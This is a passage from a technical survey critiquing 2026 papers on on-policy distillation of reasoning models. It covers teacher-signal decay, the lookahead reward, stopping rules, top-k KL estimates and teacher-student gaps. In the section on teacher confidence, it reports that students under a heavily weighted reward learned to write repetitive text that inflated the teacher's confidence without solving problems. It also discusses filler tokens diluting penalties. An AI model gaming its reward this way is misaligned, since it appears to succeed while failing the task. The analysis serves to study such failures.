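Liu, Lou and colleagues also try to prove that a diffuse teacher loses its influence on the gradient. They measure that influence by Δ, the variance of log π_T(y | h) when the student chooses y. This is a sensible measure, because a teacher can steer the student only if its log-probability differs between tokens the student might write. Their first proposition states that

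Δ ≤ (log |V|)² − H(π_T)²,

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and H is the teacher's entropy. As the teacher approaches a uniform distribution, H approaches log |V| and the bound approaches zero.

A two-token vocabulary gives a counterexample to the inequality. Suppose the teacher gives the tokens probabilities of 1 − 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶, and the student samples them equally often. The teacher's two log-probabilities differ by 13.8, so Δ is a quarter of 13.8², or about 48, but the bound is at most (log 2)², or about 0.48.

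The proof in the appendix assumes, though the proposition doesn't state it, that every log-probability lies between −log |V| and 0, so no token can have a probability below 1/|V|. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, only a uniform teacher satisfies this assumption, and its Δ is zero.

The result also fails for a vocabulary of realistic size. Suppose a teacher spreads nearly all its probability evenly over half of 150,000 tokens and assigns 10⁻¹² to each of the others. Its entropy is 94% of the maximum, and the bound is 16. If the student chooses from each half equally often, Δ is 67, because the teacher assigns very different probabilities to the tokens the student would write despite its high entropy.

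Δ is zero when the teacher is exactly uniform. Excluding one token out of 150,000 lowers the entropy by only about 0.000007, but it can make Δ very large if the student gives that token a high probability. Teachers in practice are usually far from uniform. In one measurement, the teacher's most likely token had 93.7% of the probability at sampled student histories.

The second proposition describes a feedback loop in which a weak signal lets the student drift, and the drift weakens the signal further. The proposition assumes the second step by requiring that Δ never rise as drift increases. The proof of the first step relies on the claim that a student without guidance sharpens its existing preferences. But with a uniform teacher, the reverse KL equals log |V| minus the student's entropy, so minimizing it does the opposite and makes the student more random. A more random student might also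 drift, but not by the mechanism in the proof.

The measured drops in confidence and accuracy don't depend on either proposition, but the proofs don't establish that these drops erase the training signal or that the process reinforces itself.

### Longer training responses and the lookahead reward

If late targets were useless or harmful, training on longer responses should stop helping. Liu, Lou and colleagues tested this by varying the maximum length of training responses from 3,000 to 39,000 tokens. The student was the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as before, but the teacher was Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. At test time, every student could write up to 39,000 tokens. The table shows their average scores across AIME24, AIME25 and AIME26.

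| Maximum training length | OPD | OPD with lookahead reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 36.4 | 33.9 | −2.5 |
| 9,000 | 37.2 | 38.8 | +1.5 |
| 16,000 | 37.4 | 38.6 | +1.2 |
| 39,000 | 35.1 | 39.3 | +4.2 |

The student started at 21.3, so training on responses of at most 3,000 tokens produced 94% of the largest gain OPD achieved at any length. Later targets added little, which fits the idea that they are less useful.

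Evidence that longer responses do harm is weaker. The OPD score dropped by 2.2 points between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens. Sampling eight responses to each of 90 problems gives that difference a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, and variation between training runs would add to it. Longer responses could also hurt for a reason unrelated to the teacher. Liu, Lou and colleagues found that late in training, most tokens have almost no loss, and averaging over them dilutes the signal from the few on which the models still disagree. Longer responses may add more tokens with almost no loss.

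Their remedy, the Lookahead Group Reward, encourages the student to choose tokens after which the teacher will be confident. Where the student's entropy is above 0.2, the method takes the student's eight most probable tokens and finds the teacher's highest next-token probability after each. It then subtracts the mean of these eight values from each one and divides by their standard deviation. A token earns a positive reward if it leaves the teacher more confident than the eight tokens do on average. The method can make this comparison even when the teacher is uncertain about the current token.

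With training responses of 9,000 tokens, the reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter student's average over five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark from 31.6 to 33.2. For a 7-billion-parameter student with the 32-billion-parameter teacher, the average rose from 45.8 to 48.4. The advantage was largest at 39,000 tokens, as the theory of decay predicts, but it did not grow steadily with length, and at 3,000 tokens the reward made the student worse.

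An alternative is to give each token credit for the teacher's signals on later tokens, since these also reflect the token's effect on what follows. Liu, Lou and colleagues tried this with several discount factors and never beat ordinary OPD. With some settings, the student's entropy collapsed.

### When the teacher stops distinguishing the student's options

A teacher can be confident overall and still have no clear preference among the tokens a student is likely to write. In *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call a lasting decline in this preference "local teachability collapse". They studied a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student with a much larger teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

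They divided responses to 500 training problems into 20 parts of equal length. After OPD, the average signal r was still about −0.3 late in the response, so the models still differed. But the standard deviation of r fell substantially, and a signal that is nearly the same for every token gives little indication of which tokens to change.

This decline can occur without the teacher becoming uncertain, because the two models can come to make similar predictions from the same text. In one response that the paper presents as typical, the correlation between their log-probabilities rose from −0.09 early on to 0.93 later, while the standard deviation of r fell from 2.08 to 0.61. Such agreement is harmless when both models are finishing a correct calculation, but it is a problem when the teacher carries the student's error forward, as it often did in the continuation experiments.

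*What Shared Prefixes Hide* (2026) describes a related weakening and attributes it to the history that both models share. It expresses the strength of a sampled token's signal as |r| times the size of the gradient of the student's log-probability. When the student gives the token a probability of 0.99, the gradient's size is at most about 0.014, so the product is no more than 0.042 even if the teacher gives the token only 0.05. With the same teacher probability, the product would be at least 1.15 if the student's probability were 0.5. Sampled-token OPD is therefore slow to correct a student that is confidently wrong, even with a good teacher.

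Liu, Zhuang and colleagues turn their diagnosis into a rule for when to stop training on a response:

1. At each position, take the student's four most probable tokens and find the two that the teacher ranks highest.
2. Compute the margin, which is the difference between the teacher's log-probabilities for those two tokens.
3. Average the margin over each sentence and take log(1 + average) as the sentence's score.
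4. Compare two descriptions of the scores, one with a constant mean and one with a single drop to a lower mean.
5. If the drop fits well enough to justify its two extra parameters, train only on the tokens before it, and increase their weight so that the response counts as much as before.

The comparison uses the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. For a response of 50 sentences, the drop must account for at least 14.5% of the variation in the scores. A gradual decline can also meet this requirement, because the rule compares a drop only with a constant mean. In the paper's data, the average cutoff came a quarter of the way through the response and the median at 13%.

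In one example, the student had to find the limiting probability that a sum of random variables exceeds its mean. It derived the answer, one half, before the cutoff. Afterwards it went back and forth about whether a gamma distribution is symmetric, made several false statements and returned to the same answer.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks. Prefix training is ordinary OPD applied only to the first 2,048 tokens.

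| Student | Before | OPD | Prefix training | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 24.9 | 36.8 | 39.3 | 40.1 |
| 4B | 32.5 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.9 |
| 8B | 33.8 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 55.2 |

Dropping the later tokens helped all three students, and the 1.7B student's average on five coding benchmarks rose from 48.8 to 52.8. The evidence that each response needs its own cutoff is weaker. For the 1.7B student, the best fixed cutoff, 4,096 tokens, scored 39.4, only 0.7 points below the stopping rule. The rule's score also depends on using four candidate tokens, since using 2, 16 or 32 lowered the average to between 38.7 and 39.3.

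A control in which the cutoffs were shuffled between responses scored 38.0. This supports matching each cutoff to its response, but shuffling also leaves some responses with far too little text before the cutoff and others with far too much.

Their appendix explains why discarding a weak signal can help even if it points in the right direction on average. If the later tokens contribute 10% as much useful signal as the earlier ones, and the noise in the two parts is independent, leaving out the later tokens improves the signal-to-noise ratio whenever they contribute more than 21% as much variance. Stopping early can therefore help when the later targets carry too little signal for their noise, so the gains don't show that those targets are wrong.

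### Scoring one token or several

Part of the noise comes from estimating the reverse KL with a single sampled token. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this estimate in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student and OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher.

Implementations rarely credit a token with later signals because doing so can increase the variance of the gradient estimate. If each signal and each gradient is bounded, the token-level estimate, which credits each token only with its own signal, has variance at most of order T² over T tokens. For an estimate that multiplies the sum of all signals by the sum of all gradients, the bound is of order T⁴. Doubling the response length therefore multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 16. These bounds are worst cases, not measured rates, but in a small control task variance also generally rose as later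 signals received more weight.

Keeping only the immediate signal still leaves three problems. One is that most sampled tokens had a negative signal, so the few positive ones had a large influence on training. The average signal is normally negative, though, because it equals −KL.

In one training run, the teacher's probabilities also stayed high on many tokens of bad text. The student kept reasoning after it had a valid answer, repeated "wait" many times and eventually produced malformed text in another language. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) similarly found positive signals within reasoning that had already gone wrong. It proposes a signal based on how the teacher differs from a base model.

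The third problem is that the teacher and student may split the same text, such as the tag that opens a reasoning section, into different tokens. The teacher then gives a low probability to the student's first token of the tag, even though it would write the same tag. This can make a good teacher look unreliable.

Fu and colleagues also found that the spread of the signal widened at several later positions, with more extreme negative values, whereas Liu, Zhuang and colleagues found that it narrowed. Both patterns may be real, since the two studies used different models and Fu and colleagues grouped tokens by absolute position rather than by share of the response. A developer would need to measure which pattern applies to a given pair of models, because a widening spread calls for protection against extreme values, while a narrowing one calls for less training on late tokens.

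To make the estimate less fragile, Fu and colleagues compute the reverse KL between the two models over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, after rescaling both distributions to sum to 1 over that set. They also sample rollouts with top-p sampling, which excludes the student's least probable tokens, and test masking tokens affected by differences in how the text is split.

| Method | Average of five benchmarks, one response per problem | AIME24, average of 32 responses |
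|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 36.4 | 20.4 |
| Sampled token, with mask | 40.7 | – |
| Sampled token, with top-p sampling | – | 21.6 |
| Teacher's top 32, without top-p sampling | – | 17.7 |
| Teacher's top 32, with top-p sampling | 41.7 | 23.6 |
| Teacher's top 32, with top-p sampling and mask | 41.5 | – |

The mask alone accounts for 4.3 of the 5.3 points gained in the first column. Most of that comes from AIME24, where the score rose from 10.0 to 26.7, or from three problems solved to eight. The second column is more reliable because it averages 32 responses per problem. The top-32 comparison scored 2.0 points higher than the sampled-token estimate when both used top-p sampling, but it scored lower without top-p sampling.

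The new loss needs top-p sampling, possibly because it doesn't penalize the student for putting probability on tokens outside the teacher's set. After rescaling, the loss depends only on relative probabilities within that set. A student could put 99% of its probability on tokens outside the set without penalty, provided the remaining 1% had the right proportions. Top-p sampling reduces the chance that the student writes such tokens, but the loss doesn't train the student to avoid them.

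Leaving out the rescaling is even worse. The truncated sum Σ π_S log(π_S / π_T) is lowest when each π_S in the set equals π_T / e, or about 0.37 π_T. If the set contains nearly all of the teacher's probability, the student minimizes its loss by putting about 63% of its probability outside the set. Training without rescaling collapsed in Fu and colleagues' experiments, and Liu, Lou and colleagues also found it unstable.

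Liu, Lou and colleagues combine the student's ten most probable tokens with the teacher's ten, so that tokens the student rates highly are not left out. This did slightly worse than the sampled-token estimate, scoring 29.9 against 31.6 for their smaller student and 44.6 against 45.8 for the larger. Fu and colleagues added the sampled token to the teacher's set. With this change, their average rose from 41.7 to 42.9 when they trained on mathematics alone, but fell from 41.7 to 26.9 when they alternated mathematics with a household-task environment.

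Using more of the teacher's distribution therefore makes the training signal depend less on one token, but it does not reliably produce a better student. *SWE-OPD* (2026) stores only K teacher scores at each position to save memory, because coding agents' histories can exceed 128,000 tokens. If the teacher scores a wrong token above the right one, changing K does not correct the error.

### Does confidence track correctness?

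The lookahead reward is based on the assumption that a confident teacher is useful. Liu, Lou and colleagues support this with the strong correlation between confidence and completion accuracy in the handoff experiment. Both fall as histories get longer, so they would be correlated across lengths even if confidence did not indicate which histories of the same length were better.

They also argue mathematically that if similar histories lead to similar teacher distributions, the teacher's highest probability can fall by at most a constant times the history's distance from the teacher's usual text. A large fall in confidence then implies that the history is unusual. But they use the converse, that high confidence means the history is close to the teacher's usual text, which does not follow. Repetitive text is a counterexample because it is unusual for the teacher but easy to continue.

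Students learned to exploit this loophole when the reward was strong enough. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter student's average across three AIME scores for different versions of the reward, all with training responses of 9,000 tokens.

| Measure of teacher confidence | Weight | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary OPD) | 0 | 37.2 |
| Highest probability | 0.1 | 35.7 |
| Highest probability | 1 | 38.8 |
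| Highest probability | 1.5 | 37.5 |
| Highest probability | 10 | 31.8 |
| Probability of the sampled token | 1 | 35.1 |
| Entropy | 1 | 32.5 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 30.4 |

With a weight of 10, the student tended to write repetitive text that raised the teacher's confidence without solving the problem, and it scored 5.4 points lower than ordinary OPD. At moderate weights, the distillation loss presumably limits this tendency.

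The other measures of confidence did worse than no reward. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that confidence marks good histories, especially since Liu, Lou and colleagues say that entropy and highest probability rank the candidates consistently, yet the two differed by 6.3 points. A weight of 0.1, which they consider negligible, lowered the average by 1.5 points. The gain at a weight of 1 was the same size, so differences between single runs may account for much of it.

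Another test raised the teacher's confidence directly by lowering its temperature from 1 to 0.2, which concentrates probability on its most likely tokens. Sharpening the target this way made a Qwen3-1.7B student perform worse. The paper attributes this to a larger mismatch with the student's distribution, which is plausible.

Some methods use confidence only to set each target's weight. *I-SDPO* (2026) multiplies the loss at each token by a factor proportional to exp(−βH), where H is the teacher's entropy. In the first example, with β = 1, this gives the confidently wrong teacher 2.7 times as much weight as the diffuse one. The paper acknowledges that such weighting cannot correct a confidently biased teacher. Wang and colleagues add that the entropy at a single token fluctuates too much to represent the state of a whole response.

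Low confidence is also an incomplete indicator of unreliable guidance. *Verify Before You Distill* cites a study in which neither KL divergence nor entropy fully explained how the teacher's guidance worsened at later positions.

A teacher's correct answers don't guarantee a useful training signal either. Yang and colleagues found that distillation from a teacher trained with the same recipe as the student remained ineffective even when the teacher had solved every training problem.

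## How the gap between teacher and student matters

Several papers from 2026 warn that too large a gap between teacher and student makes the teacher's targets worse, so the most accurate teacher may not give the best targets. These papers use "gap" for at least three different things, which affect a teacher's reliability in different ways. One of these gaps can be large while another is zero.

### Capability, distribution and capacity

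The capability gap is the difference in standalone accuracy between teacher and student. The distribution gap is the difference between their token probabilities on the same histories, measured by KL divergence or top-k overlap. A capacity gap exists if no setting of the student's parameters can reproduce the teacher. If a developer makes the teacher by training a copy of the student further with reinforcement learning, the capability gap may be large, but there is no capacity gap because the two models share an architecture.

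A less capable student makes more mistakes, so more queries to the teacher follow an error, which the teacher may continue. A distribution gap can make the teacher less reliable even without errors, because the student's correct work may be in a style the teacher rarely writes. Training can narrow both gaps, but with a capacity gap, some mismatch remains however long training lasts.

In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the mean reverse KL between a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher fell by only about 20% before the student's accuracy levelled off. The paper attributes this to on-policy distillation making only small changes around the starting point, but the student's limited capacity could have the same effect.

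A stronger teacher may also be better at noticing a mistake and recovering from it, so theory doesn't determine whether a wider capability gap makes targets better or worse. The size of the fall in continuation accuracy doesn't settle it either, because a stronger teacher starts higher and has further to fall. For example, if a student solves 30% of problems, two teachers might solve 60% and 90% on their own, but 45% and 70% when they take over halfway through the student's responses. The stronger teacher loses 20 points and the weaker one 15, yet the stronger one is still far more likely to succeed. A fair comparison uses either the remaining accuracy or the remaining share of the teacher's lead over the student.

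### Smaller students and a weighting rule

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* tested students of three sizes with the same teacher. Its method, importance-weighted OPD (IW-OPD), multiplies the signal r at token t by

w = 1 + 0.5 × ( 1 − Σ |r| before t / Σ |r| over the response ).

The weight starts at 1.5 and falls towards 1, dropping fastest where the models disagree most. No token gets less weight than in ordinary OPD.

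The rule starts from the distribution over responses that is closest to the teacher's within a limited KL divergence from the student's. This distribution is a geometric mixture of the two, like the bridge behind ReOPD, and it suggests weighting each history by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, raised to a power. In practice that weight was unstable and lowered accuracy when used alone, so the running total of disagreement replaced it. The theory therefore motivates the final rule but doesn't prove that it is optimal.

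The table gives averages over three mathematics and two coding benchmarks, with three training runs for each entry. The teachers, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, averaged 58.4 and 68.7.

| Student | Before | OPD, 4B teacher | Gain from IW-OPD | OPD, 30B teacher | Gain from IW-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 38.9 | 54.3 | +1.0 | 55.3 | +1.8 |
| 1.7B | 28.7 | 37.9 | +1.2 | 39.4 | +0.9 |
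| 0.6B | 12.6 | 20.0 | +1.9 | 18.8 | +1.8 |

The last gain follows from the five benchmark scores, although the paper's own average implies 1.4.

The paper reports that the relative gain in accuracy over uniform weighting grows from 4.0% to 14.9% as the 4B teacher's student shrinks from 4 billion to 0.6 billion parameters. On the five-benchmark average, the gains are 1.8%, 3.2% and 9.5%, from the largest student to the smallest. Part of this increase comes from dividing by a lower score, since a one-point gain would be 1.8% for the largest student and 5.0% for the smallest. As a share of the remaining gap between student and teacher, the gain falls from 24% to 6% and then 5%. With the 30B teacher, the gains in points show no steady trend.

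These figures measure how much a student benefits from extra weight on early tokens, not teacher error. That benefit could be large even if the teacher's later targets were perfect, for example because early choices determine the rest of a solution. The paper measured the teacher's continuation accuracy but didn't compare it between student sizes.

An ablation suggests that the benefit depends on more than position. For the smallest student, weights based on disagreement raised the AIME25 score by 5.6 points, while a simple linear decay raised it by 0.7. But ordinary OPD scores 43.3% in the ablation and 17.1% in the main results, for the same student and benchmark. The two probably used different scoring, perhaps the best of 32 attempts in the ablation and the average in the main results.

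The ordinary OPD scores are better evidence about capability. Most of the stronger teacher's extra ability did not reach its students. It was 10.3 points more accurate than the weaker teacher, but its students were only 1.0 and 1.5 points better at the two larger sizes and 1.2 points worse at the smallest. It was also slower to help. After ten updates, its students trailed the weaker teacher's by 1.5 to 3.2 points, with the largest gap at the smallest size.

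### Stronger teachers that teach no better

Rui Wang, Hongru Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation: Roles, Pathologies, and Regulations*. They distilled into two 1.7-billion-parameter students, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B. The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B after further reinforcement learning. The table shows results averaged over four sets of competition problems, from runs that capped extreme token signals.

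| | Before distillation | 1.7B teacher | 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | – | 33.4 | 54.0 |
| Base student | 0.7 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Post-trained student | 8.7 | 33.4 | 34.4 |

The paper concludes that the stronger teacher is worse for the base student and better for the post-trained one. The differences between teachers are only 0.6 and 1.0 points, which is weak evidence that the better teacher depends on the student. The paper also describes the base student as stuck near 2% on AIME25 with the 4B teacher, but its results list 13.5% for that run.

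The difference between the students is much larger. Both students have the same architecture as the 1.7B teacher, so neither has a capacity gap with it. The post-trained student, from which that teacher was made, matched the teacher's score, while the base student ended 23 points lower. The student's starting point mattered far more than capacity, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the base student's lower ability from the effect of its different style.

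To explain the differences between teachers, Rui Wang and colleagues define informativeness as the average signal per token on correct responses minus the average on incorrect ones. Informativeness stayed negative for the strongest teacher but rose from negative to positive for the best teacher.

Informativeness can be negative even when the teacher gives correct responses a higher average log-probability than incorrect ones, because the signal subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's average log-probability is −0.5 on correct responses and −0.9 on incorrect ones, and the student's averages are −0.2 and −0.7. The average signals are then −0.3 and −0.2, so informativeness is −0.1.

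*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives evidence against this measure. The student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, learned from two teachers: JustRL-1.5B, which was made from the student by reinforcement learning, and the slightly more accurate 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The student closed over 80% of its gap to JustRL but gained nothing from the larger model. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same result with these models. Yet the average signal separated correct from incorrect responses about equally well for both teachers, scoring 0.73 for JustRL and 0.75 for the larger model, where 0.5 is chance.

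Initial overlap didn't predict this result either, because the successful teacher started with the lower overlap. The paper suggests that the 7B model had little new to teach because it was trained in the same way as the student. A reverse experiment supports this. When JustRL-1.5B was the student, both DeepSeek models returned it to about its level before reinforcement learning, even though the 7B model scored slightly higher than JustRL. Whatever made the 7B model more accurate on its own had little effect on its targets for JustRL's text.

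In another comparison, overlap did predict success. Of two 4-billion-parameter teachers with similar accuracy, the one with more initial overlap produced the better base student. Fine-tuning the base student on 200,000 responses from the other teacher before OPD also raised overlap and final accuracy, although it also gave the student much more training. A small distribution gap seems to help a student learn from a teacher, but the gap can also be small because the teacher has nothing new to teach.

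### Distributions that are far apart

In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied a teacher and student with much less overlap. Their student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, learned from either the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family or Qwen3-30B-A3B, which reasons at length before answering. They measured both teachers on the student's own text.

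| | 7B, same family | 30B, other family |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's perplexity | 3.03 | 3.71 |
| Reverse KL per token, one-token estimate | 0.182 | 0.405 |
| Top-5 overlap | 0.719 | 0.635 |
| Mean length of teacher's own responses | 1,083 | 3,946 |

The student improved steadily under on-policy distillation with the 7B teacher, but with the 30B teacher its responses reached the 8,192-token limit within 55 updates and its accuracy fell. All three ways of computing the reverse KL failed, including one that covered 100 tokens at each position.

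One analysis divides student responses into two regimes by the ratio of the student's probability for the response to the teacher's. In the consensus regime, the ratio is near 1 and the training signal is close to zero. In the rejection regime, the ratio is very large, so the signal penalizes the response without indicating a better one.

Large positive signals are rare in either regime. The teacher's probability divided by the student's averages at most 1 over the student's responses, so at most 1% of those responses can be 100 times as probable under the teacher as under the student. This limit does not apply to responses that are improbable under the teacher.

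However, the regimes don't distinguish the successful pairing from the failed one. Student responses averaged 1,115 tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio averages about 203 for the 7B teacher and 452 for the 30B teacher, which puts both deep in the rejection regime. Small disagreements add up over a long response, but a student can evidently still learn from them.

The comparison also changes capability along with distribution. On six benchmarks, the student averaged 16.0, the 7B teacher 19.0 and the 30B teacher 68.6, or 46.0 when limited to 8,192 tokens. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) provides a cleaner test, in which teacher and student learned to move towards different targets on a plane. The angle between the targets controlled the mismatch. At 30° and 45°, on-policy distillation worked whether or not it credited each action with later signals. From 60°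 upwards, the student more often reached places where the teacher was unreliable, and crediting earlier actions with later signals passed the teacher's noise back to them. This shows that distribution alone can cause the problem, but a simple navigation task does not show how often it does so in language models.

A mismatch in end-of-response tokens may also explain part of the collapse with the 30B teacher. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) found that base students and post-trained teachers often end a response with different special tokens. OPD then suppresses the student's end token because the teacher gives it a low probability, so responses keep growing. Liu, Jiao and colleagues also paired a base student with a post-trained teacher.

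In one setting in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026), treating the two endings as the same reduced the share of responses that hit the length limit from 95% to 25%. The same study also set the teacher's log-probability for an ordinary token to −10 wherever the student wrote it, and the student learned to use other tokens. A large disagreement between teacher and student did lasting harm only where the response needed a particular token that the student could not produce.

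Rui Wang and colleagues report that their post-trained student wrote ever longer responses. Differing end tokens are a less likely cause, since this also happened with a 4B teacher. They blame averaging the signal over a response. If the signals in a failed 400-token attempt add up to −40, the average is −0.1, and adding 1,600 neutral filler tokens brings it to −0.02. A student can also raise the average by stopping after an opening that the teacher scores highly. Neither improves the answer. But in the common form of OPD, a token receives no credit for later tokens, so nothing directly rewards adding filler. Averaging may only weaken the penalties in responses that are already long.

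### Telling the student what to write

Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization (TGPO), by Liu, Jiao and colleagues, trains the student to write the teacher's most probable token at every point in the student's own text. This loss is forward KL with all the target probability on one token. TGPO also rewards correct final answers, and the weight on the teacher's tokens falls to zero after 200 updates.

| Average on six benchmarks | 1.5B student | 7B student |
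|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.0 | 19.0 |
| OPD | 16.2 | 25.7 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 32.2 | 43.4 |
| TGPO | 33.5 | 45.6 |

The reward accounts for most of TGPO's lead over OPD, and the teacher adds 1.3 and 2.2 points. With a constant weight on the teacher's tokens, the 7B student scored 44.1, only 0.7 points higher than with the reward alone. When the gap between teacher and student is this large, the teacher's preferred tokens seem to be useful guidance early in training but a poor final target.

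To justify using one token, they measured the probability the teacher gave its most likely token at 36,585 positions in text the student had generated, equivalent to about 33 responses of average length. The mean was 93.7%, the median nearly 100%, and the fifth percentile 56.7%. They don't explain how they chose the positions or break the figures down by depth or correctness. The result shows that a teacher can be very confident on text from a student with a quite different distribution, but it doesn't show that the teacher's most likely token was a good one.

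### Choosing a teacher for each token

If a gap makes a teacher unreliable only at some histories, a second teacher could replace it there. Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility Matters*, chose between two teachers at every token. They first split a student's shortfall from an ideal policy into the teacher's shortfall from that policy and the student's shortfall from the teacher. The first part depends only on the teacher's standalone accuracy, so the teacher's failures on student text count toward the second.

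They bound that second part by summing √(KL/2) over the student's histories. With a KL of 0.01 at each of 2,000 tokens, the bound is 141, far above the largest possible difference in accuracy, which is 1. Their main theorems use a simplified model in which the student adjusts only its final layer. In this model, the student learns faster from a teacher with similar internal features or, if the features are equal, from a more confident one. These results describe how quickly the student approaches the target and don't address whether the target is right.

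They also argue that choosing the best teacher at each token cannot be worse than using a fixed teacher. But they minimize the drop in the chosen teacher's chance of success caused by the student's tokens. That drop is zero for a teacher that always fails, so the rule could select a useless teacher.

The experiments are more persuasive. On one task, writing GPU code, the student initially succeeded 9.6% of the time. OPD from a specialist in such code lowered the success rate to 4.5%, and OPD from a general reasoning model lowered it to 6.1%. Using whichever of these teachers was more confident at each token raised the rate to 22.4%, and using whichever was closer to the student raised it to 14.3%. On prompts that combined a mathematics problem with a GPU task, choosing the closer teacher worked best, with 4.4% of responses correct on both parts, compared with 2.8% for the better single teacher.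 On ordinary coding problems, choosing a teacher at each token made little difference.

Wei and colleagues suggest that a teacher's closeness to the student is the better guide when the teachers are fine-tuned relatives of the student, and that the teacher's confidence is better when both teachers are distant. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, for a few settings. Still, two teachers that each harmed the student when used alone helped it when combined, which suggests that their usefulness varied within a response.

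### Comparing the pairings

The continuation experiments give the most direct evidence about which gap between teacher and student predicts the teacher's loss of accuracy. The table gives percentages, and "lead" means the teacher's accuracy minus the student's.

| Teacher → student | Parameter ratio | Measure | Early | Late | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-4B-Base | 1 | Lead, from the prompt and at 90% | 48.5 | 9.9 | 20% |
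| DeepSeek 7B → DeepSeek 1.5B | about 5 | Lead, from the prompt and at 90% | 17.1 | 6.9 | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct → Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4 | Accuracy on failed responses | 82 | 29 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct → Qwen3-0.6B | 6.7 | Accuracy on failed responses | 89 | 38 | 43% |
| JustRL 1.5B → DeepSeek 1.5B | 1 | Lead after 1,000 and 16,000 tokens | 37 | 2 | 5% |

The last row comes from *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, which doesn't name the models for this test but used that pair in the experiment just before it. The row includes only responses longer than 16,000 tokens, most of which are probably failures, so its 5% isn't comparable with the other rows.

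Parameter count is the worst predictor of how much of its lead over the student a teacher keeps. In both studies that tested two pairings, the teacher kept more of its lead in the pair with the larger teacher-to-student size ratio. Zhang and colleagues' two Qwen3 models had the same size and architecture, yet the teacher lost four fifths of its lead, so a capacity gap can't explain the loss.

The capability gap explains the losses only slightly better. It fits the first two rows, where the larger gap goes with the larger loss, but not the next two, where the weaker student's text caused a smaller loss. The 0.6-billion-parameter student also failed on easier problems, which may have helped the teacher recover. Liao and colleagues' comparison of ReOPD with ordinary OPD didn't show a clear trend with the capability gap either.

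Distributional distance fits the first two rows best. The DeepSeek models write in the same long style, while the Qwen3 pairing probably combined a thinking teacher with a student that answers directly. Zheng and colleagues' perplexity results for a single teacher-student pair also fit this explanation, though harder problems may account for them.

The evidence that the distance between teacher and student matters is still indirect, because none of these studies measured both distance and continuation accuracy for several teacher-student pairs. A direct test would have several teachers continue the same student responses and compare each teacher's accuracy with the probability it assigned to those responses.

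## How the length of the task matters

Teachers usually do worse late in a student's response, but length itself may not be the cause. A longer history is more likely to contain an error, and it can drift further from what the teacher would write. If errors alone cause the decline, the teacher's targets stay good to the end of a correct response, and a rule that discards all late tokens throws away some useful ones.

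### A model in which only errors matter

Suppose the student makes one error per 4,000 tokens on average, at random points. The teacher reaches the right answer from 93% of histories without an error and from 29% of histories with one, however long they are. After n tokens, its average accuracy is

0.29 + 0.64 × exp(−n / 4,000).

| Tokens, n | Histories still without an error | Teacher's accuracy at n | Average over all positions up to n |
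|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78% | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 4,000 | 37% | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 16,000 | 2% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Length has no effect of its own in this model, even though the third column looks like decay with length. The model is only an illustration, and its error rate is invented. Its two accuracies come from *Recovering Reliable Supervision*, where 0.93 was the lowest value along correct responses and 0.29 was the value at the last cut of incorrect ones. That experiment sorted responses by their final answer rather than their first error, so the correct responses may contain errors that the student later corrected.

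An experimenter could test the model against true decay by marking the first error in each response and plotting the teacher's accuracy against length separately for histories before and after it, using the same problems at every length. Both lines should be flat if the model is right and slope downwards if there is true decay. The experimenter could also compare students. Under the model, if one student errs a quarter as often as another, the teacher's accuracy should fall a quarter as fast along the more accurate student's responses. To isolate the effect of distance from the teacher's usual text, the experimenter could have the teacher reword a history while keeping every step, including the wrong ones. If the teacher's accuracy then rose, wording would matter as well as errors.

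Accuracy stays level along correct responses, which favours errors as the main cause. The curve that Liu, Lou and colleagues fitted to their handoff experiment counts against a constant error rate, because it falls fastest after about 7,000 tokens, whereas the model with a constant rate falls fastest at the start. Errors could still be the cause, because a student may err more often later in a response.

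### Tokens and turns

An agent that takes 30 turns of 512 tokens each writes 15,360 tokens, about as many as a long mathematics response, but mistakes have different consequences in the two tasks. A student that finds a wrong step in a proof can redo it, and the problem is unchanged. An agent that puts an object in the wrong place has changed the room, and the environment's later replies reflect that change even if the agent no longer sees its own earlier text.

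In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied OPD on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and in shopping and science environments. On ALFWorld, the KL divergence between teacher and student rose from turn to turn. With students of up to 1.7 billion parameters, it also rose during training, while success fell to nearly zero. They conclude that accumulated errors push the student outside the teacher's support. However, KL measures disagreement, and they acknowledge that the student's inability to imitate the teacher could cause the same rise.

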